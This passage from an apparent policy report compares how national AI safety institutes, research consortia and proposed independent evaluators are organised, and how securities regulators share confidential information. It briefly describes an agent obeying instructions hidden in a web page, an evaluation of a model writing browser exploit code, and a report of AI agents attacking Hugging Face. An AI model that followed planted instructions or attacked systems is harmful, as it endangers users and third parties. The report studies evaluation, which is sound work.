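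In September 2025 J-AISI released a free testing tool, with its source code and test data, because companies had found it hard to turn the written guides into tests. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. More than 30 organisations take part in separate working groups, which began with robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. Despite this participation, J-AISI has not shown that the guides made any product safer.

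Its most ambitious joint project is JAI-Trust, which is building benchmarks for generative AI used in Japan. Eight groups cover bias, harmful conversations, false information, field-specific risks, attempts to bypass safeguards, data leaks, AI agents and security. Nearly 500 people attended a presentation of the work in May 2026. One group's slides, *JAI-Trust* (大塚, 2026), separate tests for accidental failures from tests of resistance to deliberate attack. The distinction matters because an agent that behaves well with ordinary users may still obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page.

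These institutes are well suited to testing AI in Japanese or Korean, which requires local knowledge more than access to secret information or a large staff. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and a list of offensive stereotypes compiled in the United States will miss many that matter in Japan. Singapore and Japan have worked on joint tests across languages through the Network.

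J-AISI recently began publishing tests of individual models too. On 30 October 2026 it reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the method. J-AISI gave the model 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model had to write code that exploited the flaw and submit it to a scoring tool, which ran the code and awarded up to 16 points. Full marks meant the model could make the program run any code.

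In a misleading first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. J-AISI's staff checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had not called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was kept and passed back to it, then tested both models again.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level |
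|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 8.70, and the US centre's was about 9.8. The US centre took the best of three attempts at each task, while J-AISI allowed one, so the results agree fairly well. J-AISI could not tell which of the three settings had made the difference. It also warned that V8 was running without a browser's other defences and that the models might have learned about these flaws during training.

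The exercise shows why a country might want its own testers even for a model others have already examined. An institute that only coordinated others' work could easily have passed on the first result, and Japanese companies would have concluded that the new model was harmless. The test was also cheap. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours. But J-AISI was slow. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, and on 2 October J-AISI was still reporting, based on the older model, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open models only to a limited extent.

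### No sign of access to unreleased models

The models in that test were already public. There is no public evidence that a leading developer gives unreleased models to any of the three institutes. CFG reported in 2024 that Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, but did not say whether this happened before the model's release.

The institutes' agreements with developers focus on evaluation methods. J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes a memorandum with Anthropic to exchange information on how companies can evaluate a model's abilities, limits and risks. J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covers cybersecurity. According to the news site Digital Today, the Korean institute and OpenAI agreed to share knowledge of evaluation in high-risk fields and to work on tests suited to the Korean language and society, but left the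 specific tasks and timetable for later. None of these published descriptions mentions access to models.

In its March 2026 report, J-AISI observed that the British and American institutes evaluate models with private companies, and concluded that Japan "needs to explore" similar cooperation. Three months later, the government released a draft revision of its AI plan that promised closer work with foreign agencies and developers. The government was concerned about the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, particularly from models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported in November that Japan was planning to ask American AI companies for early access to such data. The data would help defenders fix their systems, but it would not give Japan a model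 to test.

This record fits the expectation that a hosted institute has less influence over companies. It does not show that hosting is the cause, because the UK institute also has access to state secrets and far more staff, and the US centre is in the same country as most of the leading developers.

Japan may soon provide a better test. Its government wants to double J-AISI's staff, to about the size of the American centre's. If J-AISI then had the skills to test advanced models and developers still withheld unreleased ones, a staff shortage would be a much less convincing explanation.

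### Whether distance has bought credibility

J-AISI's tests offer modest evidence that its findings are protected. It published scores for Claude after signing a memorandum with Anthropic, at a time when the White House had stopped the US centre from reporting on leading American models. It also published the failed run alongside the corrected one, when it could have left the failed run out to protect its image.

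But these findings were easy to publish. The most worrying result concerned a Chinese model, and the US centre publishes results of that sort too. J-AISI also did not need Anthropic's permission to test a model already on sale. A serious flaw in a large Japanese company's product would be harder to publish, because the economy ministry would have an interest in promoting the product. J-AISI has not yet published a result that would show how its host and the ministries react.

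The host may hardly matter, because a ministry that sets the budget and lends the staff can get its way without giving orders. Officials on loan have to think about the ministry jobs they will return to. J-AISI has not published how many of its staff are on loan, so this is hard to check. The argument is well founded for Japan in other respects, since J-AISI accepts government directives, runs the expert group on Japan's AI guidelines for business jointly with the economy ministry, and describes itself in its annual report as "operating as part of a government agency".

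The number of ministries involved may protect J-AISI more than its host does. A single minister would find it difficult to suppress a finding quietly when 12 ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work. This is consistent with Hanretty and Koop's finding that independence depends partly on how many political actors must agree to a change. But involving so many bodies also slows the institute. J-AISI complains in its report that its "multi-layered" governance system makes it hard to respond quickly, and that limits on civil-service pay make it hard to recruit.

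### Changes of government and decisions from above

The Korean institute has survived a change of government that could have ended it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law within days of its opening, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the election that June. A year later, the institute had the same name, host and director. A comparable change of party in Washington soon led to a new name and mandate for the American institute.

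The text of the AI Basic Act also changed, but Article 12, on the AI Safety Institute, kept its title and place. Article 7 provided for a National Artificial Intelligence Committee in the version translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), but provides for a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy in the later version (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

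ETRI may partly explain why the institute survived the change of government, because the institute's staff belonged to a laboratory that would exist whoever won the election. But the law explains its survival equally well, and Lee was enthusiastic about AI and had no obvious quarrel with the institute. The Korean case shows that a hosted institute can outlast the government that created it, but it doesn't show that one could survive a government that wanted to close it.

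Japan is less of a test because both prime ministers since Kishida have come from his Liberal Democratic Party. One of them, Sanae Takaichi, has expanded the institute's role. Yang reports in *Japan quadruples chip and physical AI spending, deepens state backing for Rapidus* that her cabinet was in office by December 2025. Singapore has had the same governing party since 1959.

Better evidence shows governments making the important decisions themselves. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported a draft of the plan to double J-AISI's staff, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. In Korea, the memorandum with OpenAI grew out of two meetings between a vice minister of science and senior OpenAI officials. The ministry announced the memorandum, which extended an agreement it had signed with the company in October 2025.

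These decisions helped the institutes, so the hosts had no reason to object. They do show that a developer or foreign partner has to go beyond the host for anything larger than a technical project. IPA and ETRI can manage staff and research, but they have not set the size of their institutes or arranged access to the companies the institutes want to work with.

### Who signs an agreement and who is bound

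Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a president, prime minister or foreign minister can bind a country to a treaty because of their office. Almost anyone else needs specific authority from the state. The head of a hosted institute would normally lack this authority, so the institute instead signs memoranda, which commit at most the institute itself.

When J-AISI signs an agreement in its own name, it is hard to tell who is bound by it. Its memorandum with OpenAI names two parties, OpenAI OpCo, L.L.C. and the Japan Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and its memorandum with Anthropic follows the same pattern. Neither title includes IPA or a ministry. Yet J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization", and its secretariat is part of IPA. If a staff member leaked a company's secrets, the company would probably have to seek redress from IPA or the person responsible.

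J-AISI also needed partnership agreements with the five Japanese organisations that work with it, including its own host, IPA. A memorandum between J-AISI and a foreign institute would therefore not automatically bind RIKEN, a leading research laboratory and one of the five. J-AISI reports that its partners have different rules and computer systems for managing information, so before sending a confidential result, a foreign body would have to find out which partners would see it and under whose rules.

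The Korean arrangement is clearer in practice. The institute and OpenAI signed their memorandum at ETRI's Seoul office, following talks held by the ministry, and a ministry official publicly supported it. The ministry is not named as a party, but OpenAI can also rely on its own agreement with the ministry. This gives OpenAI more assurance than the institute could alone, but it also brings the minister back into a relationship that ETRI, as host, was supposed to keep at a distance from the minister.

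Hosting an institute at a university or public agency can have one legal advantage. If the host has its own legal personality, it can sign an ordinary contract, including a confidentiality agreement that a court can enforce. Nanyang Technological University could in principle promise a developer damages for a leak, which an international memorandum would normally not provide. But if national law forbids an institute to pass on a company's data, its host cannot override that prohibition by contract.

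Much technical cooperation needs no agreement. On 8 and 9 October 2026, 30 people from the Japanese and Korean institutes met for the institutes' first joint technical workshop. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, the Korean side presented its work on attacks on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and they discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. 春夏冬 notes that J-AISI's announcement mentioned no signed document and no plan for next steps.

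## Research consortia: Canada, France, India and China

Japan's institute relies on partner laboratories but has its own director and secretariat. In a research consortium, the members do most of the work. A government that already funds several good laboratories can set up a consortium quickly, without recruiting a large team or passing a law. Someone still has to choose the research, protect confidential data, deal with foreign governments and settle disputes among the members. None of the four countries below seems to have published a procedure for settling these disputes, so whoever controls the money probably decides them.

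### Canada's two research streams

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, describes an office inside the innovation ministry that handles policy and international relations, and two research streams. CIFAR, an organisation that funds scientists at universities across Canada, manages projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, runs projects that the government chooses.

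Researchers have most of the influence over CIFAR's stream. CIFAR announced a scientific committee with members from the National Research Council and the three national AI institutes, Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii. The institutes employ many of the people likely to apply for the grants, which gives the committee's members an interest in what CIFAR funds, though this is hard to avoid in a small field.

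CIFAR's programme received C$27 million, more than half of the original budget. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors decided to begin with known current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI could threaten human survival. The ministry's remit is wider and, according to the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's web page, includes systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". A minister with a particular question about such systems can commission research from the National Research Council, but cannot count on CIFAR's researchers to propose it.

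By late 2025 the government had started 13 projects in its own stream, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robots and autonomous agents. CIFAR had funded ten short, high-risk projects and two longer collaborations, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on models that handle some dialects badly. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, puts CIFAR's awards for 2025 at C$2.4 million, less than a tenth of its programme's funding.

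Canada also announced a partnership with Britain on alignment research in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). CIFAR then committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the UK institute's Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

The institute has been slower to settle its role in testing advanced models. The Logic reported that around the time of the launch, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release. The institute has since signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Cohere was a natural place to start, but the models that most worry governments come mainly from American companies.

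In June 2026, the Canadian government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Government of Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The strategy also offers C$130 million to turn AI research into products (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii stand to benefit from that money, so they help guide safety research while the government pays them to commercialise AI.

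The ministry represents the institute abroad. On 13 October 2026, Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister. They agreed to share information on the risks of advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They plan to use Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing arrangement among Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CIFAR's researchers can publish with British colleagues, but the two governments intend to share secrets through officials who already have clearance to see them. Canada's memorandum with Australia is also between two government departments.

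Canada has a government unit with a research consortium attached. In 2024, before the unit opened, the post *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute warned that placing the new body in a single department would limit its authority and reach. Because departments often struggle to share data, the post suggested agreements between the new body and other departments, and possibly a legal power to demand access to models. The AI bill that might have provided such a power never became law. The warning about reach was reasonable within Canada, but the ministry's involvement has helped abroad because foreign governments can sign agreements with it.

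### France's institute with no legal existence

France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) is closer to a pure consortium. The government launched it on 31 January 2025 with four members, which LNE (2025) lists:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
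- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation

Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, described how INESIA is set up in the interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025). INESIA has no legal personality, and the government created no new entity. It is directed by the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE) and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which reports to the prime minister.

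INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone, own a computer or sign a contract. To give it access to an unreleased model, a developer would need an agreement with one of its members or with the state. If both ANSSI and Inria needed access, the agreement would have to cover both, even though ANSSI is a security agency and Inria is a research institute whose academics want to publish.

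A dispute between the members would go to the DGE and the SGDSN, whose priorities also differ. The DGE promotes French business, while the SGDSN protects national security and is the parent body of ANSSI. If they disagreed about whether to publish a flaw in a French company's model, the prime minister's office would probably have to decide.

Building INESIA from existing bodies let France start with experienced testers. LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. In May 2024, eight months before INESIA's launch, LNE and Inria signed an agreement to build an AI evaluation programme together, and Inria had worked with the other members for years. INESIA gave this cooperation a common strategy and a name that foreign institutes would recognise.

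INESIA published the first work under its own name 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) dates the publication to 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes a research day at which the institute presented research on how AI affects the security of critical information systems.

The members have also published in other combinations. ANSSI led *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), a study of AI's cyber risks, with the other three members as well as the defence ministry's AI agency and the data protection authority CNIL, which does not belong to INESIA. German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies were among those that co-signed the English version. On the same day as INESIA's first publication, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN, but not LNE, released PANAME with CNIL. PANAME is a free software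 library that attacks a model to find out whether it has memorised personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*).

As with the Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024, it is hard to tell what INESIA adds to its members' own work. This matters little to someone who wants to use PANAME, but more to a finance minister deciding whether INESIA deserves funding or a foreign institute deciding whom to contact. On cyber risks, the foreign agencies already had a French counterpart in ANSSI and did not need INESIA.

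The clearest sign of dedicated funding is a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation that Inria launched in autumn 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). It seems to be the programme that Le Voyer said Inria would lead for INESIA. Inria will therefore have considerable influence over the agenda, whatever the four members formally agree.

INESIA also has a broader job than most of its foreign counterparts, because it helps the French authorities apply the EU's AI Act. Le Voyer said it would develop tests for all the systems the Act covers, including those unrelated to advanced models. This role might eventually allow the EU AI Office to share confidential findings with France, but the Office would have to send them to a particular authority or laboratory, since INESIA is not a legal entity.

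In France, the think tank Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* had called for a stronger body, a national AI authority that would assess the performance and risks of the latest systems and help companies manage them. It proposed opening an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step. INESIA resembles that centre, but France has not built the authority.

### India's hub and China's association

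India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and described it as a hub with spokes. The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry. The spokes are universities, research institutes and companies that take on its projects, on subjects such as bias, deepfakes and removing information from a trained model. The ministry chooses and funds the projects, so it sets the agenda even though it does little of the research.

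In 2024 the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees over five years for the whole mission, of which only 205 million (about US$2.5 million) was for safe and trusted AI. The spokes can still produce useful work with that funding, since an Indian university may already employ the right linguists and engineers, but the money would not pay for a team able to test every major model. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government tasked the institute with giving technical advice to a new group of officials who coordinate AI policy.

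China's AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association presented itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. It seems intended mainly to represent Chinese expertise abroad, whereas the Canadian and French consortia exist mainly to do research.

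The association's members do the technical work themselves. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The laboratory did not need the association to do this, and it kept control of its models and data. A member that disagreed with the association could presumably also publish its own view, within the limits that the Chinese state places on everyone.

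| | Canada | France | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs it | Innovation ministry | DGE and SGDSN | Electronics and IT ministry | The association's members, with an unclear degree of state direction |
| Who does the research | National Research Council and researchers funded by CIFAR | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN | Universities, institutes and companies | Member universities and laboratories |
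| Known money | C$50 million over five years, and another C$50 million promised in 2026 | €13.5 million for Inria's evaluation programme | About US$2.5 million for the wider safety pillar | No budget announced at the launch |
| Who deals with foreign governments | The ministry | The state, or a member with its own counterparts | The ministry | The association informally, the government for commitments |

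### The American consortium of 280 members

The US institute used a consortium for advice. The Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofit groups, and membership peaked at more than 280. Members signed research agreements with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as red teaming and AI-generated content. The institute itself dealt with foreign governments and arranged tests of unreleased models separately with each developer.

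A body with many members is well suited to writing standards, because the companies that will have to use a testing method can explain where it fails. It would be bad at handling secrets, since competitors sit in the same meetings. Large companies can also try to steer the guidelines towards what they already do, although with so many members no single company could easily do this alone.

The members had little protection when the government changed its priorities. In March 2025 NIST sent them a revised agreement, in which it dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it wanted them to contribute and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". The government renamed the institute three months later. The centre now lists six jobs on its web page, and running a consortium is not one of them. Its agreements with five developers appear to have become much more important.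 A broad membership did not help the institute keep its mandate, perhaps because 280 organisations with different interests had no reason to defend it together.

### An endowed institute that never sees a model

Some reformers think evaluators, or at least the people who judge AI policy, should work entirely outside government. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes a freestanding research institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

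Wallsten argues that AI policy lacks basic concepts, as nuclear strategy did in the late 1940s, and that people who say "AI safety" may mean any of at least four different things. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which became an independent nonprofit in 1948, and their associates spent about 15 years developing concepts for nuclear strategy, such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. These concepts later helped governments negotiate. Wallsten's institute would model competition between AI developers, study which agreements governments could verify, and assess every year whether companies' safety frameworks change what they do.

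He explains why existing bodies will not do this work. Governments can redirect their own institutes. Universities can close a successful centre, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Company-funded groups tend to settle for whatever all their members can accept. Wallsten therefore wants an endowment that donors could not take back, a separate board and an office away from any capital city.

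He exaggerates the failures of the government institutes. He writes that the American institute was "dismantled" and that much the same happened to the British one, but both kept testing models for cyber and biological risks. His point about political fragility still fits the American institute well.

An irrevocable endowment would be good protection against capture. The institute would need roughly $240 million to $300 million to spend $12 million a year indefinitely, at a typical spending rate of 4 to 5 per cent. That is a lot to ask of donors who would give up all control, but it is possible. Wallsten notes that Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews the company's decisions about online content. The founders would still choose the first trustees and researchers, and Wallsten acknowledges that these choices would shape the institute for years.

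Wallsten deliberately gives the institute no access to companies' models. He argues that access depends on goodwill, which makes researchers less willing to criticise, and that the nuclear strategists "did not need enriched uranium" to develop their theories. He cites a study of OpenAI's published safety framework as an example of valuable work that needs only public documents. The study found that the framework let the chief executive override safety decisions.

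The nuclear comparison supports Wallsten's argument less than it seems to. Albert Wohlstetter, one of the strategists he names, did not need uranium, but his study of bomber bases drew on secret Air Force information. Wallsten also wants his institute to establish the facts after something goes wrong. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face covered the agents' reasoning and communication, which an outsider could hardly have reconstructed without the company's records. An institute without access would have to rely on what the company, the government or a body like METR chose to release.

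A private institute also could not make agreements on a state's behalf. Foreign officials might find it easier to talk to than a government agency, and its ideas could influence both sides, as RAND's eventually did. But it could not promise that its home government would share or protect a test result. Wallsten's proposal would complement a national testing body, since he leaves model testing to safety institutes and companies.

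### A clearinghouse for private auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers a way to test models without putting all the testers in government. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote the proposal, which would work in four steps:

1. A new federal clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits private auditors.
2. Developers who opt in pay fees to the clearinghouse.
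3. The clearinghouse uses the fees to support the auditors, including new firms.
4. It assigns an auditor to each audit, so that the developer cannot pick one.

The last two steps address a weakness in private auditing. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient with it. An auditor who is paid from a common fund and assigned by someone else risks much less by writing a harsh report. Garcia and Siegel Singh point to the audit of public companies' accounts, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

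They claim that safety testing still relies "entirely" on developers and the firms that developers select, which leaves out the British and American government tests. But the public can no longer see what the American centre finds in leading American models, so an accredited auditor with the right to publish its findings would still be useful.

Access is the weakest part of the plan while participation is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, and one that had joined could threaten to leave. If a few large companies paid most of the fees, their departure would damage the auditors' finances. Congress could solve this by making audits compulsory, or government buyers could require them. Private auditors would also lack the classified information that governments use to test for biological and chemical risks, unless the clearinghouse arranged security clearances for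 them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which they believe have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body. A president who wanted favourable audits could pressure the officials who accredit and assign the auditors. This would be harder to keep quiet than rewriting one agency's report, because several firms would know about it and some might object.

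The clearinghouse would have an advantage over an endowed institute in international cooperation because, as a federal body, it could make arrangements with its foreign counterparts. The United States and another country might agree to accept each other's accredited auditors, for example. But the auditors would be private firms bound by contracts with American developers, so a foreign government could not expect them to hand over a result without the developer's permission.

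### What a loose form is good for

The Canadian and French consortia never had much authority, and the ministries and security agencies behind them kept what they already had, so neither country gave up authority to gain breadth. Few single institutes could study courtroom evidence, dialects, robots and cyber defence at once, as these consortia do. But under this arrangement nobody outside the ministries is clearly responsible for the results, and having many small projects may leave too few people for the hardest task, testing the most advanced models.

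So far, mostly indirect evidence supports the expectation that consortia share methods well and confidential results badly. Canada's institute has taken part in joint tests of models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and anyone can use PANAME. Canada and Britain turned to intelligence channels that long predate their institutes for sensitive information. No consortium is known to have leaked a company's secrets, although none is known to have received many.

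China has the most to gain from a loose institutional form. The Canadian ministry does not list it among the Network's ten members, and Wallsten describes China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation as an alternative to the Western-led process. The association lets Chinese scientists meet foreign institutes without Beijing having to join anything. It also lets foreign governments hear from leading Chinese researchers without appearing to endorse China's diplomatic plans. If a meeting goes badly, either side can treat it as a conversation among academics.

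Because of the same looseness, a foreign official cannot easily tell whether a Chinese professor is passing on the government's view, testing an idea for it or speaking personally. The association also cannot promise that a Chinese company will fix a flaw, or that the state will not exploit one it learns about. A foreign institute could safely publish a joint test with the association, but would want an agreement with the Chinese government before sharing a dangerous finding.

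## Financial regulators: sharing confidential information across borders

Securities regulators pass confidential records to foreign counterparts thousands of times a year. They need to, because a trader in one country can manipulate shares in another through a company registered in a third. Since 2002 they have done much of this under one memorandum of understanding, run by their association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) states that its signatories do not intend to create legally binding obligations. It has still lasted 24 years, largely because its signatories have legal powers at home that most AI institutes lack.

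### One request, from Washington to London

The British Court of Appeal's 2010 judgment in *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA & Ors* records a single request in unusual detail. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was suing Andreas Badian and others in New York over trading in the shares of Sedona, an American company. Amro had lent Sedona $2.5 million and could take shares instead of repayment, so it would receive more shares if the price fell. The SEC alleged that in 2001 Badian had secretly driven the price down for Amro's benefit. By July 2009 the SEC knew that a London accountancy firm, Goodman Jones, held papers that could show who owned Amro and a connected company, Creon.

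1. On Friday 24 July the SEC emailed the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. It asked for ownership records, correspondence and bank statements, and explained that it had only until the end of August to finish gathering evidence.
2. On Monday the FSA's staff telephoned to ask why the SEC wanted papers on Creon, which its court complaint did not mention, and why the request covered so many years. The same day, they asked Goodman Jones to hand over the papers voluntarily.
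3. On Tuesday Goodman Jones replied that it owed its clients confidentiality, and suggested that the FSA use its statutory powers. The SEC answered the FSA's questions in writing.
4. The FSA considered whether the SEC would do the same for Britain, whether British law had a similar offence, how serious the case was, and whether helping was in the public interest. On 3 August it appointed two investigators, who ordered the accountants to produce the papers the next day.
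5. On 11 August the FSA clarified a vague phrase in the order and allowed Goodman Jones to tell its clients.

Goodman Jones already had some of the papers and could have met the deadline, but it wanted an order because it could not hand over its clients' records voluntarily. A legal power can therefore help willing firms cooperate as well as compel unwilling ones.

Amro and Creon went to court on 17 August, and a High Court judge cancelled the order because it went beyond what the SEC had alleged in New York. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2010. It held that the FSA could ask a foreign regulator sensible questions but did not have to second-guess the answers. The regulators took 11 days to turn the request into a compulsory order, and the courts then took six months to decide whether the order was lawful. By then the SEC needed the papers less urgently.

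The companies also argued that the SEC's request had not complied with the memorandum. The court found this irrelevant, because the conditions for using the FSA's powers were in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 "and not elsewhere". The memorandum gave the two regulators a procedure and a reason to expect help, but only the Act could compel an accountant to produce documents.

The Act also makes it a crime for the regulator to disclose confidential information without consent unless an information gateway applies. Regulations under the Act create gateways for particular kinds of recipient and purpose, including one that lets the regulator disclose information to help an overseas regulator do its job. Without that gateway, the FSA could have collected everything the SEC wanted but could not have sent it without consent.

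### What the signatories promise each other

Signatories of the IOSCO memorandum promise each other the "fullest assistance permissible". This includes the records needed to reconstruct a trade, the names of the people who really own the companies involved, and statements from witnesses.

The regulator that receives the information may use it for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related enforcement, including criminal prosecutions. Any other use requires the sender's consent. The recipient must keep the information confidential. If it receives a legally enforceable demand for the information, it must notify the sender before complying and raise whatever legal exemptions it can.

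A regulator can refuse a request that would make it break its own law, that duplicates a criminal case at home, or that does not follow the agreed procedure. It can also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which could cover almost anything. But it must give reasons, and it may not refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country. British law does let the regulator consider whether the conduct would be legal in Britain, and on the Court of Appeal's reasoning the statute would prevail if it conflicted with the agreement.

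Any signatory can leave with 30 days' notice, but it must keep protecting information it has already received, and cooperation continues on requests made before it gave notice. These terms are sensible for an agreement that nobody can enforce, because a regulator can share confidential information without relying on its partner's next government to remain a member.

The numbers below come from IOSCO (2022), IOSCO's annual report for 2024 and Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, which reproduces a 2012 IOSCO announcement.

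| Period | Signatories | Requests or exchanges in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 8 in the first year | 56 in 2003 |
| 2006–2012 | 86 in 2012 | About 520 in 2006 and over 1,600 in 2010 |
| 2021–2022 | 129 in 2022 | 5,532 in 2021 |
| 2024 | 130 | 6,359 |

Membership has grown by only about half since 2012, while annual use has roughly quadrupled since 2010, so regulators that were already members must be using the memorandum much more. The figures do not show how many requests produced useful evidence or how long the answers took, and IOSCO has an interest in presenting the memorandum as a success.

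Individual cases are more persuasive. In 2010 and 2011, six foreign regulators helped Australia's securities regulator pursue a former fund manager who had made about A$1.41 million from insider trading through offshore accounts. According to Mondo Visione, the Australian regulator obtained court orders and a criminal conviction in less than seven months.

### Proving legal power before signing

A regulator can join only after showing that it has the legal power to obtain the information and send it abroad.

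IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the procedure. The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the text of every law it relies on. It must show, among other things, that it can get bank and trading records, find out who owns a company, and help a foreign regulator even when nobody has broken the law at home. It must also identify any secrecy law that might interfere. A team of experts from other regulators checks the answers, often asking for more detail over several months. A screening group then makes a recommendation, and three senior IOSCO chairs decide. A rejected applicant can appeal to IOSCO's board.

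The applicant can rely on another government body for a power it lacks, such as the power to obtain bank records, provided it explains how.

Members that fail the test can join a separate list, Appendix B, if they commit to seeking the powers they lack. They also learn which provisions of their law are inadequate. IOSCO suggests that they use this information to press for new legislation, and its experts will assess a draft bill before it goes to a vote. A regulator can therefore tell its finance minister which provisions are keeping the country out, which is more useful than a general appeal for better cooperation.

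In 2012 IOSCO's members agreed to publish a watch list, starting in January 2013, of members that had not signed. They also agreed to offer those members technical and political help, and to consider limiting their influence over IOSCO's decisions. IOSCO now requires regulators to sign before they can become full members.

Countries did change their laws. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* reported that South Korea and Uruguay, for example, moved from Appendix B to full membership after IOSCO told them what to change. At the end of 2024, six members were still in Appendix B. The test was probably a major reason for the changes, but some countries had other reasons to act, such as attracting foreign investors or satisfying the International Monetary Fund, which uses IOSCO's principles to assess financial systems.

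The test covers what a regulator may legally do but not whether it responds to requests, which is a serious gap. Signatories can complain about each other, and penalties range from a compliance deadline to public notice, suspension and expulsion. IOSCO introduced a handbook with time limits for handling these complaints only in October 2024, 22 years after the memorandum began. Expulsion would also harm the other regulators, because they would lose access to information in the expelled regulator's country.

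IOSCO's members approved the text of an enhanced memorandum in 2016 and began accepting applications the following year. It adds powers to obtain auditors' working papers, compel people to testify, freeze assets, and get subscriber records from telephone and internet companies. Regulators have been slower to join than IOSCO expected. By May 2025 the enhanced memorandum had about 30 signatories, less than a quarter as many as the original. Legislatures are probably warier of letting a regulator freeze someone's assets for a foreign government than of letting it send a copy of a bank statement.

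New laws can also obstruct an arrangement that used to work. European data protection rules cast doubt on transfers of personal data to regulators outside Europe, so in 2019 IOSCO's members needed a further arrangement with extra safeguards. By the end of 2024, 63 of them had signed it.

### The Basel Committee: common rules and published grades

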